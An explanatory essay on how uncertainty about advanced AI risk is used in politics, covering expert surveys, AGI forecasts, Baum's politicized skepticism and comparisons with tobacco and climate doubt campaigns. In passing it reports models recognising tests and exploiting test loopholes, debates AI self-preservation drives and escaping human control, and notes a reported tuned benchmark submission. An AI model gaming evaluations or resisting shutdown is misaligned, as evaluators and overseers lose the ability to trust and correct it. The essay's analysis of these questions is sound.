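# How scientific uncertainty about AI risk is used in politics

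## What is uncertain about AI risk, and how doubt becomes political

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that highly capable AI systems cause large-scale harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Researchers disagree about how likely such harm is, and the evidence is incomplete. Legislators, companies, lobbyists, campaign groups and candidates cite this uncertainty when they take positions on AI risk, some as a reason to wait before regulating and others as a reason to regulate now.

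Supporters and opponents of AI regulation can cite the same inconclusive test result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, says that in 2025 several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. A legislator who wants binding rules can say that the developers failed to show their products were safe, while a legislator who opposes the rules can say that nobody showed they were dangerous. The opponent may also ask about marginal risk, meaning the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Both legislators describe the result correctly, but they disagree about what a government should do when a test is inconclusive,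 and examining the test more closely will not settle that disagreement.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, opens with the problem of deciding which existential risks (roughly, dangers to humanity's survival) governments should act on. Concrete evidence of such a risk may come too late to be useful. But governments also have to set priorities among speculative dangers, and they spend little effort on alien invasion, for example.

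### Four kinds of uncertainty

People who call AI risk "uncertain" may be referring to any of four questions: what current tests measure, whether laboratory results hold outside the lab, how capabilities will develop, or whether a probability for an unprecedented event means anything. Evidence that reduces uncertainty about one question can leave the others as uncertain as before.

Before releasing a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, developers test it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on these tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky the model will be once people use it. Models often do worse in practice than benchmarks suggest, because real tasks contain complications that the tests leave out. But models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and to exploit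 loopholes in the test, so an evaluation may miss a dangerous ability. Even accurate results need interpreting. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, noted significant disagreement over what a model's measured skill at AI research implies for the pace of progress. It then helped run a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with strong records at prediction, to find out where they disagree.

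It is uncertain how well laboratory findings about AI predict what happens outside the laboratory. In experiments, AI-generated text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text. But according to evidence that Bengio and colleagues gathered up to December 2025, researchers had documented the use of AI for manipulation in the real world without finding it to be widespread. The same uncertainty is more serious for biological weapons. A model may supply expert-level laboratory instructions, but an attacker still has to obtain materials and do the work, and it is hard to say how much these barriers reduce the risk. Better tests of the model would not settle this, because the uncertainty is about what people can do with the instructions.

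How AI capabilities will develop is also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 slows or stops because of a shortage of data or energy, continues at its recent rate, or speeds up dramatically because AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. A legislature that drafts a rule around today's models is therefore making a forecast about that progress, even if it doesn't state one.

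The last kind of uncertainty concerns probability. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods of analysing frontier AI risk, adds a worse condition, in which nobody can even think of all the events that matter. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King call this "radical uncertainty". Human extinction caused by AI is the standard example of an event for which people quote probabilities without agreeing on what those numbers are based on.

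Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI have very little basis. They say a forecaster can use induction, deduction or personal judgment to persuade a skeptic. Induction means reasoning from past cases, as a car insurer does, but extinction by AI has no reasonably similar past cases. Deduction means reasoning from a trusted model of the system. Scientists can do this for asteroid impacts, partly because they have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to large ones, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each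 other.

A good track record does not rescue the numbers either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always states the true probability and another who does the same except that she never goes below 1%. The second overstates every very small risk, sometimes by orders of magnitude. To be 95% sure of telling them apart by their scores, a judge would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. (They have the two answer different questions, which inflates the count, but a judge would need a great many even if both answered the same ones.)

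Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. He gave the number as his current best guess because a phrase like "significant risk" leaves readers unable to tell whether they disagree with him. That seems a reasonable defence of stating a probability despite the uncertainty, but it gives a legislator no particular reason to believe the number.

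Very low estimates are also hard to trust, as *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains for catastrophic risks in general. Any calculated risk assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If *r* is the risk when the argument holds, *s* is the risk when it fails, and *q* is the chance that it fails, the overall risk is (1 − *q*)*r* + *qs*. For example, if an argument yields a risk of one in a million but has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is one in a thousand, the overall risk is about eleven in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of error. The same formula can also lower a high estimate. If an argument for a 10% risk has an even chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is 1%, the overall risk falls to 5.5%. So doubt about methods does not favour either side in advance. Aryeh Englander made much the same point in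 a reader's comment at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, arguing that if the forecasts are unreliable, the essay's own claim that restrictive policies would probably *increase* the risk looks doubtful too.

### How far experts disagree

Surveys of experts give some idea of how much their views vary, and show how easily a reader can draw opposite headlines from the same answers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He collected responses from 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. Respondents rated nine statements about AI risk, said how well they knew various technical terms, and read one of four randomly assigned passages before rating the statements again.

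About 77% of survey respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. These answers are compatible, since someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still want researchers to be concerned about it. In political debate, however, a campaigner for regulation will quote the 77% and an opponent will quote the 43%, both accurately.

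Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and believed that future systems will have no goals of their own and that operators can always switch them off. The other saw it as an uncontrollable agent, and expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation. The "tool" group tended to know less of the AI safety literature. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Another term, "scalable oversight", refers to methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew this concept well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

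Field suggests that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. His data are consistent with this but support it only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The assigned passages barely changed respondents' views, though a short passage is a weak test. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers through the AI safety fellowship that funded his work. The survey's abstract is also a small example of how findings change when they are shortened. It states that only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence,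 whereas the results section gives 21% as the share who knew the concept well or fairly well.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ even more visibly. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters expect it in 2047.

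The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecasts much earlier dates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder has arrived when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

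The 2028 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they predict different things. One group is predicting the automation of programming inside an AI company, and the other a system that beats most professionals in every office job and that a panel then agrees to call AGI. The forecasts also assume different conditions. In a later update, the AI Futures Project said that it had not been clear about this before, and that its dates would now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Anyone who quotes one of those dates to a legislature as a plain prediction leaves out the assumption about government, which is the one that matters most to legislators.

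A real disagreement remains after these allowances. The AI Futures forecasters expect that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks fairly soon after the automated coder arrives. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thinks a gap of five years or more between the two would be quite unlikely if one counted the automation of hardware research.

A disagreement about how much AI helps programmers today can shift the group's forecast by more than two years. Its simplest model takes the speed-up that AI now gives programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate until the speed-up reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median guesses are a present speed-up of 2 times, a doubling time of five months and a final speed-up of 20 times. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21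 months. If the other two guesses stay the same, a present speed-up of 4 times, which staff at the AI company Anthropic reported in an internal survey, would shorten the wait to about 13 months. The low end of a METR study, 1.04 times, would lengthen it to nearly four years, though METR thought that figure was biased downward. The forecasters list many such weaknesses in their work, and they revise their forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks how Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

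In April 2026, the larger panel was asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR posted a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This one result hardly discredits a forecast for 2050, but it suggests that the panel may underestimate near-term progress. On the AGI question, panelists also have to predict what panelists will agree on, which is not quite the same as predicting AGI. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after critics found an error involving a similarly framed question.

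### The evidence dilemma

This uncertainty puts governments in what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. The review does not resolve this dilemma or make policy recommendations. Its contributors include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned publicly about AI risk, as well as Narayanan and Kapoor. Contributing did not commit them to every sentence, but it does suggest that people who disagree sharply about how likely the risks are can work from a common account of the evidence.

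People in this debate differ over how strong the evidence of a risk must be before a given policy is justified. Advocates of "evidence-based AI policy" hold that binding rules, especially burdensome ones, should rest on demonstrated rather than conjectured risks. Narayanan and Kapoor ground a version of this position in political legitimacy. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that stops developers from releasing models openly owes an explanation to everyone who would have benefited from those models, and a forecaster's hunch is not enough to justify the restriction. There is also a practical argument for waiting. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing specific safeguards against future AI to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars.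 Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote him at length in *AI Risk Skepticism* in order to rebut him.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI systems already operate in the world, so the car exists in some form, and that safety methods may take longer to develop than the systems that need them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers another argument for acting. It draws a comparison with the engineers who warned NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, who also had no large statistical trials to draw on. When a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options, the paper argues, the decision-maker has to work with rough and contested probabilities because there are no others. One objection is that this reasoning would let anyone block anything by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. The paper answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster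 are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject those numbers. If the numbers carry even crude information, inaction needs a defence too, but if they carry none, the case for burdensome rules needs a different basis.

Both sides can at least want better evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, calls on policymakers to establish more transparency and reporting by frontier developers, because the reports would help research. Less evidence is needed to justify a reporting rule than a ban. But reporting is still a burden, and it may take years for the reports to settle any disagreement.

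### Intellectual and politicized skepticism

In a 2018 paper on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, Seth Baum proposed terms for two kinds of skepticism. Baum is the executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which summarizes the paper in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*. Intellectual skepticism, which includes the doubts described so far, is doubt expressed in order to understand a question better. When people express doubt in public for some other purpose, Baum calls it politicized skepticism. He thought industry might one day exploit doubts about superintelligence. He also acknowledged that the line between the two kinds is not always clear and that someone can make a single statement with both motives.

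Suppose a biologist publishes a paper arguing that laboratory studies exaggerate how much AI would help someone build a weapon. She believes it and wants colleagues to check it. A trade association for AI companies then sends the paper to every member of a legislative committee a week before a vote. By Baum's definitions, her publication is intellectual skepticism and the mailing is politicized skepticism, even though the paper is the same. The terms describe how a person uses doubt, so they cannot be used to classify papers as honest or dishonest.

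The association might then invite her to testify, and she might accept partly to explain her findings and partly because she thinks the bill is bad. Most testimony has mixed motives like these, since few people appear before a committee with no view about what it should do. "Politicized" should therefore not mean "illegitimate". Baum's term also does not cover the reverse case, in which people emphasize risk to serve other aims. A company may advertise the dangers of its product to seem responsible or powerful, and a campaign group may stress them to raise money. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that in parts of the AI safety community, a high estimate of the probability of doom has become a way to signal commitment.

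Motive is hard to establish from the outside. The trade association's staff may sincerely believe the paper. They may also have passed over five others that pointed the other way, which would give the committee a slanted picture even if nobody lied. To show bad faith, one would want internal documents in which the association admits what it denies in public, or at least a record of it demanding strict proof from opponents and none from allies. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy show how tempting it is to discuss motives without such evidence. They sort skeptics' arguments by the kind of mistake they find in them, and in their introduction they promise to reveal the critics' motivations "implicitly". Later they concede that they cannot in good faith say whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive, which is the sounder position. When the Tech Policy Podcast, from the think tank TechFreedom, interviewed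 Kapoor and linked to his essay on extinction probabilities, it brought a skeptic's argument to a policy audience. A listener cannot tell from this whether the host or the guest wanted anything beyond a good discussion.

A bad motive would not make the doubt wrong either. If the biologist has found a real flaw in the laboratory studies, the flaw exists no matter who pays to mail out her paper, and the way to answer her is to run a better study. Motive matters more to a reader who cannot check the work. A committee member with a week to decide and no training in biology has to rely on other people's word, so she can reasonably ask who chose this paper and what they left out.

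### Where doubt enters politics

In the United States, AI regulation usually starts with a bill in Congress or a state legislature. Its drafters immediately face the question of how much evidence is enough, because they have to decide which models the law covers and what it requires of their developers. A process rule requires steps such as testing or disclosure, while a substantive rule limits what companies may build or sell. Supporters of a substantive rule can expect opponents to ask for stronger evidence, because a mistaken one does more harm.

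Companies and other groups pay lobbyists to influence legislation. Lobbyists meet lawmakers and their staff in private, often bring research, and may ask for weaker rules or for rules that suit their clients. Critics call the second outcome regulatory capture, because the rules then favor the industry they are supposed to govern. At a hearing, witnesses speak to a committee in public and answer questions, so a researcher may have a few minutes to present a forty-page argument. When a government agency proposes a rule, it generally invites written comments of any length from anyone.

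A governor or the president may veto a bill after it passes, and will often publish reasons. State laws can also be pre-empted, which means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. In disputes over pre-emption, uncertainty about AI can support either the view that one national rule should wait until the risks are clearer or the view that states should try different rules in the meantime.

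Super PACs can take the argument over AI risk to voters during elections. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. It can spend to support or defeat a legislator who voted for an AI bill, and its advertisements have even less room than a hearing to explain why researchers are unsure.

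## What the tobacco and climate disputes show

Critics who accuse AI companies of exploiting scientific doubt usually compare them with tobacco companies. American courts examined the tobacco campaign in unusual detail and had the companies' own papers as evidence, so historians know a good deal about what its organisers believed and intended. Baum calls their method the "tobacco strategy". They tried to persuade officials and the public that the science behind a risk was unresolved, and argued that the government should therefore leave the product alone.

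### How the tobacco companies used doubt

On December 14, 1953, the heads of most of the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*, they thought they faced a crisis because evidence against smoking had reached the popular press. According to the D.C. Circuit's 2009 federal appeals ruling in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al*, they responded by jointly hiring a public relations firm and agreeing that no company would advertise its cigarettes as less risky than a rival's. Such advertising would have reminded smokers that cigarettes were dangerous.

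On January 4, 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the United States. They claimed that smoking had not been proven to cause lung cancer and that cigarettes were not harmful, and they called for more research. The industry continued to maintain that the question was open for more than forty years.

The companies also paid for research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the public relations executive John W. Hill convinced the chief executives to support science rather than shun it. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, through which they could fund and amplify scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt 2012) argues that the campaign depended on creating such conflicts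 between academics and the industry. The sugar industry had set up a similar research foundation in 1943, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, and the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett.

Tobacco company lawyers directed some of the research that the companies funded. The Department of Justice adds, in a brief opposing the companies' petitions to the Supreme Court (*Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*), that the companies regularly cited the results as disinterested without disclosing that they had paid for them. A law firm ran one supposed "learned society" on indoor air with money from Philip Morris and British American Tobacco.

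In 1972 Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, summed up nearly twenty years of this work for the institute's president. The wiki SourceWatch quotes him describing a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Courts later found that the industry had also issued many outright denials. The approach Panzer described lasted because someone who only calls a question open has little to retract when the next study comes out. He said the strategy also included encouraging objective research as the only way to resolve the question, which made waiting sound like respect for science.

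The industry's demand for proof had the same effect. S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, later called such a demand "always a formula for inaction and delay". Companies could also slow the officials assessing the evidence. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how Philip Morris designed a "sand in the gears" strategy, which Congressman Thomas Bliley helped carry out. The strategy delayed a US Environmental Protection Agency risk assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992.

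Most of this effort was aimed at officials and the public, who could not judge the studies for themselves. The companies paid more than $600 million to run the Tobacco Institute, whose staff issued press releases and brochures and tried to discredit scientists who disagreed. In 1994 R.J. Reynolds secretly created a coalition called "Get Government Off Our Back" to fight federal regulation of tobacco. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) found that the company drew support from the public and legislators by hiding its involvement.

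### Why the internal documents matter

The best-known document of the campaign is a nine-page proposal from 1969, in which someone at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson suggested adding editorial text to advertisements to answer critics of smoking. "Doubt is our product," the writer said, because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and a way to establish a controversy. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* names the writer only as an educated guess, as Robert Pittman, a marketing supervisor. The company developed the advertisements for its Kool brand and tested them on focus groups.

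The proposal is weaker evidence of deceit than its fame suggests. Its writer plainly wanted to create a controversy, but also hoped to tell people "the real facts about smoking and health", and a list of objectives filed next to the proposal calls the link with lung cancer a "false conviction". An employee who sincerely believed that cigarettes were harmless could have written both documents. Showing deceit also requires evidence that the people behind the company's public statements knew smoking was harmful.

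Other documents supply that evidence. According to the Department of Justice, the companies had already documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke when they issued the Frank Statement. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote a memo on how the industry might be damaged by a forthcoming report from the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats it as evidence that top executives knew the dangers of smoking by then. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that the "open question" strategy was meant to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". British American Tobacco staff described one international committee's aim as "defensive research aimed at throwing up a smoke screen". The government chose these quotations to win its case against the companies,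 but they come from findings of fact that the companies did not challenge on appeal.

After a nine-month trial with almost 14,000 exhibits in evidence, the judge concluded that it was "absurd to believe" that senior executives, including heads of research, did not know their statements were false. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit doubted that anyone could prove a corporation's intent to deceive by adding together what different employees knew. If a scientist in one department worries about a product and a publicist in another sincerely denies the danger, the company has been careless but has not necessarily lied. The court upheld the verdict because the evidence allowed the trial judge to infer that the same executives knew the internal research and approved public statements that contradicted it.

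American law protects attempts to persuade a legislature, and the companies claimed that protection. The judges refused it because it does not cover deliberately false statements, and said they were not dealing with "accidental falsehoods, or sincere attempts to persuade". By the same reasoning, a trade association that sends legislators a slanted selection of honest papers may mislead them without committing fraud.

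Outsiders had to wait a long time for this evidence. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry (1995)* appeared 41 years after the Frank Statement and introduced a series of studies of the Brown & Williamson papers. It drew on material from an anonymous source, Congress and a former executive's private papers.

### Fossil fuels and the demand for certainty

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the tobacco strategy into later disputes, including those over acid rain and global warming, and found some of the same scientists involved in several of them. Money was part of the explanation, but many of the people who promoted doubt opposed regulation on ideological grounds and feared what a government might do once an environmental problem was proven. This makes motive harder to judge, because people who oppose regulation on principle may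 believe the doubts they repeat.

ExxonMobil resembles the tobacco companies more closely. Baum cites it as a company whose own scientists confirmed the science of climate change while it professed skepticism in its publicity campaigns. Comparing what its scientists wrote with what its publicists told the public gives the same kind of evidence as the tobacco documents, but the appeals court's question of whether the people who approved the publicity knew about the research still applies.

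Political advisers also saw that the appearance of scientific disagreement was useful. In a 2002 strategy memo, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz told his clients that voters believed scientists had reached no consensus on global warming, and that voters' views would change if they came to think the science was settled. Project Syndicate quotes the memo in an article on manufactured doubt. Like the 1969 tobacco proposal, the memo does not establish what its author believed about the science.

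In *Doubt Is Their Product* (2005), an article in Scientific American, the public health researcher David Michaels distinguished the uncertainty inherent in science from "manufactured uncertainty", two things people conflate when they call a risk uncertain. Some uncertainty is inherent because researchers cannot feed poisons to people to see who gets cancer, so they extrapolate from animals and from exposures that have already happened. A company manufactures uncertainty when it hires researchers to cast doubt on unwelcome studies, or promotes its reassuring drug trials and hides the others. Gilbert (2009), reviewing Michaels's later book of the same title, describes business interests that press for scientists to explore every remaining uncertainty before anyone makes a policy decision.

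The sociologist William Freudenburg and colleagues described the logic of such arguments in 2008. Most scientific findings are probabilistic, so if officials may regulate only when they are certain, opponents can defeat or delay most regulation, even where the evidence is strong. Once certainty is accepted as the standard, opponents can easily point to something scientists do not know, and they do not have to show that a product is safe.

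The usual counterexample is John Snow, who mapped cholera cases in London in 1854, traced them to one water pump and recommended removing its handle. Scientists identified the bacterium about thirty years later. Snow's case shows that waiting for certainty can be foolish, but removing a pump handle was cheap and easy to undo. An expensive or permanent measure might reasonably need better evidence than he had. Few serious skeptics of AI regulation ask for certainty. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, ask only for something firmer than a forecaster's judgment. In a short speech, asking for better evidence sounds much like asking for certainty. A listener can tell the two apart by asking what evidence would be enough, because someone with a real evidentiary standard should be able to answer.

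### Baum's forecast and the position in 2026

Baum asked in 2018 whether doubt about superintelligence would develop as doubt about smoking and climate change had. He took no position on whether the doubters were right, but he thought their arguments could become an even more effective political tool than either. The table compares his reasons with the situation in 2026.

| Condition | What Baum saw in 2018 | Position in 2026 |
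|---|---|---|
| Regulation would threaten profits | Several large corporations had AGI projects, but nobody knew how profitable AGI would be | Present: companies sell general-purpose AI to the public, and the EU has rules for its developers |
| Companies can quote independent skeptics | Many AI researchers were skeptical, partly because earlier hype had fallen short | Present: many of Field's respondents thought catastrophic risks overstated |
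| Research cannot easily remove the uncertainty | Superintelligence did not exist, so nobody could study it directly | Largely present: developers can test current models but not future ones |
| Leading experts have a stake in the answer | The people who knew the technology best would be the ones building it | Present, although some of those experts warn about the risk |
| Companies can shape public opinion directly | Facebook, Google and others controlled major channels of information | Present as an opportunity: chatbots have added another channel |
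| Industry leaders dislike regulation | A survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs found mostly liberal views, but opposition to regulation | Mixed: some companies have supported particular AI rules and others have fought them |

Most of these conditions make it possible for companies to politicize skepticism, but companies may not do so. When Baum looked for politicized skepticism in May 2018, he found little. Skeptics were not running advertising campaigns or other expensive operations, and they mostly did not attack scholars who worried about superintelligence. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had published a quotation comparing one of those scholars, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to Donald Trump, but he then apologised, which Baum took as a sign of how civil the debate still was.

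Baum did see hints of politics in skepticism about superintelligence. AI had gone through "winters", when funding and interest collapsed after grand predictions failed, and some academics seemed to play down superintelligence to protect the field's reputation. Executives such as Mark Zuckerberg had also expressed skepticism. One commentator suggested that Zuckerberg wanted people to think of software as friendly because his business depended on it, but Baum acknowledged that this might be conjecture.

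The part of his finding about money is out of date, since AI companies and investors have put money into super PACs for the 2026 elections. This spending does not by itself show that anyone is paying to spread doubt, because a super PAC can attack a candidate who supports regulation without mentioning scientific evidence. There is less sign of change in how scholars are treated. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), an article that applies the tobacco comparison to AI, describes no campaign to discredit individual researchers like the one the Tobacco Institute ran.

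Baum's list of corporations with AGI projects included Baidu, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Uber, but not OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit, or Anthropic, which did not yet exist. Leaders of both have talked openly about catastrophic risk. Baum partly anticipated this. He cited a survey of 45 AGI projects in which only two dismissed concerns about risk, and he suggested that companies might express concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for nature. Because his forecast covered both companies that deny the danger and companies that advertise it, it is hard to prove wrong and is more useful as a list of things to watch than as a prediction.

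### How far the tobacco analogy holds

*The perils of ignoring history* offers a sensible way to test such an analogy. It notes that food is obviously different from tobacco, and that the companies differ too, and then compares how the two industries responded to concerns that their products caused harm.

AI companies resemble tobacco companies in some respects. They could make enormous profits, which regulation could reduce. Hiscott points out that they do much of the research on AI safety and have become more secretive about the results, and that many academics who study AI have taken money from them. These ties give companies a way to influence research, but they do not show that any particular result is wrong. Her most concrete example of misconduct is a report that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a benchmark. If true, Meta misled people about how good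 its product was, which is different from hiding a danger.

Opponents of AI regulation often call for more study, as the tobacco companies did. Many scientists who are worried about AI do too, as does the Singapore Consensus, so the call alone is poor evidence of motive. A company's actions are better evidence. A company that wants an answer can let outsiders test its product and can publish unfavorable results, whereas the tobacco companies suppressed theirs. AI companies' growing secrecy counts only somewhat against them, because they also have competitors to worry about and may have good reason not to publish instructions for misuse.

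Tobacco companies were disputing the link between smoking and cancer before scientists had reached a consensus on it, although people who reject the analogy usually reply that the link was settled science and that AI risk is not. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the trial judge's opinion, Kessler (2006) found that the evidence grew from 1953 but that scientists did not reach a consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. The companies' claim in 1954 that the question was open therefore had some truth in it, and their lawyers argued half a century later that the pledges in the Frank Statement were not false when the companies made them. The companies were at fault because they privately recognised the growing evidence while publicly denying it, and kept denying it for decades after the consensus.

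AI differs from tobacco more in the kind of evidence available than in the lack of consensus. By 1953 researchers had linked smoking to actual cases of lung cancer, but they have no comparable set of past AI catastrophes to count. *The science of spin* defines manufactured doubt as deliberate misrepresentation of "knowable facts", which helps to separate claims about current AI systems from claims about future ones. A company knows how its current model performed on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and it can lie about the result as a cigarette company could. It cannot know whether a future system will escape human control. An executive who calls that risk exaggerated may be wrong, or may have bad reasons for saying so, but he is not hiding a known answer.

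The tobacco companies agreed among themselves never to suggest that one brand was safer than another, whereas some AI leaders publicise the dangers of what they are building. Hiscott acknowledges this limit of the analogy, then gives a cynical reading in which these leaders exaggerate the danger so that regulators will depend on them for guidance. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* likewise treats talk of superintelligence as deliberately political.

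Tobacco history gives some support to this suspicion, because the companies did not always resist regulation openly. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document written for a large British-based tobacco company. Researchers learned from it that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing were ineffective, and promoted them to head off binding rules and gain access to governments. An AI company could make safety promises for the same reason, but nobody has shown with evidence of this quality that any particular company has done so. Critics should also not count both denial and admission of risk as signs of bad faith, because then no company could clear itself.

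The largest gap in the comparison is the lack of internal documents from AI companies. Hiscott relies on incentives, funding patterns and press reports, and cites no memo in which an AI company's executives accept a danger that they publicly deny. The tobacco papers took four decades to come out, so the absence of similar AI documents does not prove much about the companies' honesty, but it limits what a critic can fairly claim today. Under the appeals court's reasoning, even a leaked warning from an AI safety researcher would not be enough. A critic would want evidence that the executives who assured a legislature that a model was safe had seen test results showing otherwise.

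The tobacco case shows that a profitable industry can exploit honest scientific uncertainty for decades, and that outsiders may be unable to prove it at the time. It doesn't show how likely AI companies are to do the same, partly because historians study an unrepresentative set of cases. They write about tobacco and asbestos because the products turned out to be deadly and the industries' documents became public. They rarely write about industries that asked for more research and turned out to be right, so the famous cases don't show how often industry doubts are mistaken. The analogy also has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

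A legislator can use the lessons of the tobacco dispute without deciding whether anyone in the AI industry is lying. She can ask witnesses to disclose who funded their research, and ask companies for all their safety test results instead of a selection. If a company says the evidence is too weak to justify a rule, she can ask what it has done to strengthen the evidence.

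## Formal models of when doubt justifies waiting

The tobacco companies asked for more research in bad faith, but such a request can also be sensible. Philosophers and economists have built simple models of when it makes sense to wait for evidence before acting. A legislator can use these models to work out what she would have to believe, besides that the evidence is weak, for waiting to be the better choice, but not to learn how dangerous AI is.

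### The argument for waiting

People who say it is too early to regulate advanced AI usually begin by arguing that the evidence is weak. To reach that conclusion, they must also assume that a binding rule is costly, that a mistaken rule is hard to remove, that better evidence will arrive if the government waits, and that little harm will happen in the meantime.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best defence of the claim about weak evidence in their essay for AI as Normal Technology. They find no sound basis for estimates of extinction risk and give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. Under one common scoring rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster does better to report a number near the top of her range. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to take up forecasting. These errors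 would matter greatly in a cost-benefit calculation, because even a 1% chance of billions of deaths would seem to justify halting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place the burden of proof on anyone who cites a high estimate to restrict what others may do.

*a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they make forecasters accountable, as anyone can check who has predicted AI progress well. That is a good reason to use forecasts of benchmark scores or economic effects, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour, but a much weaker reason to use forecasts of extinction, which nobody has a track record of predicting.

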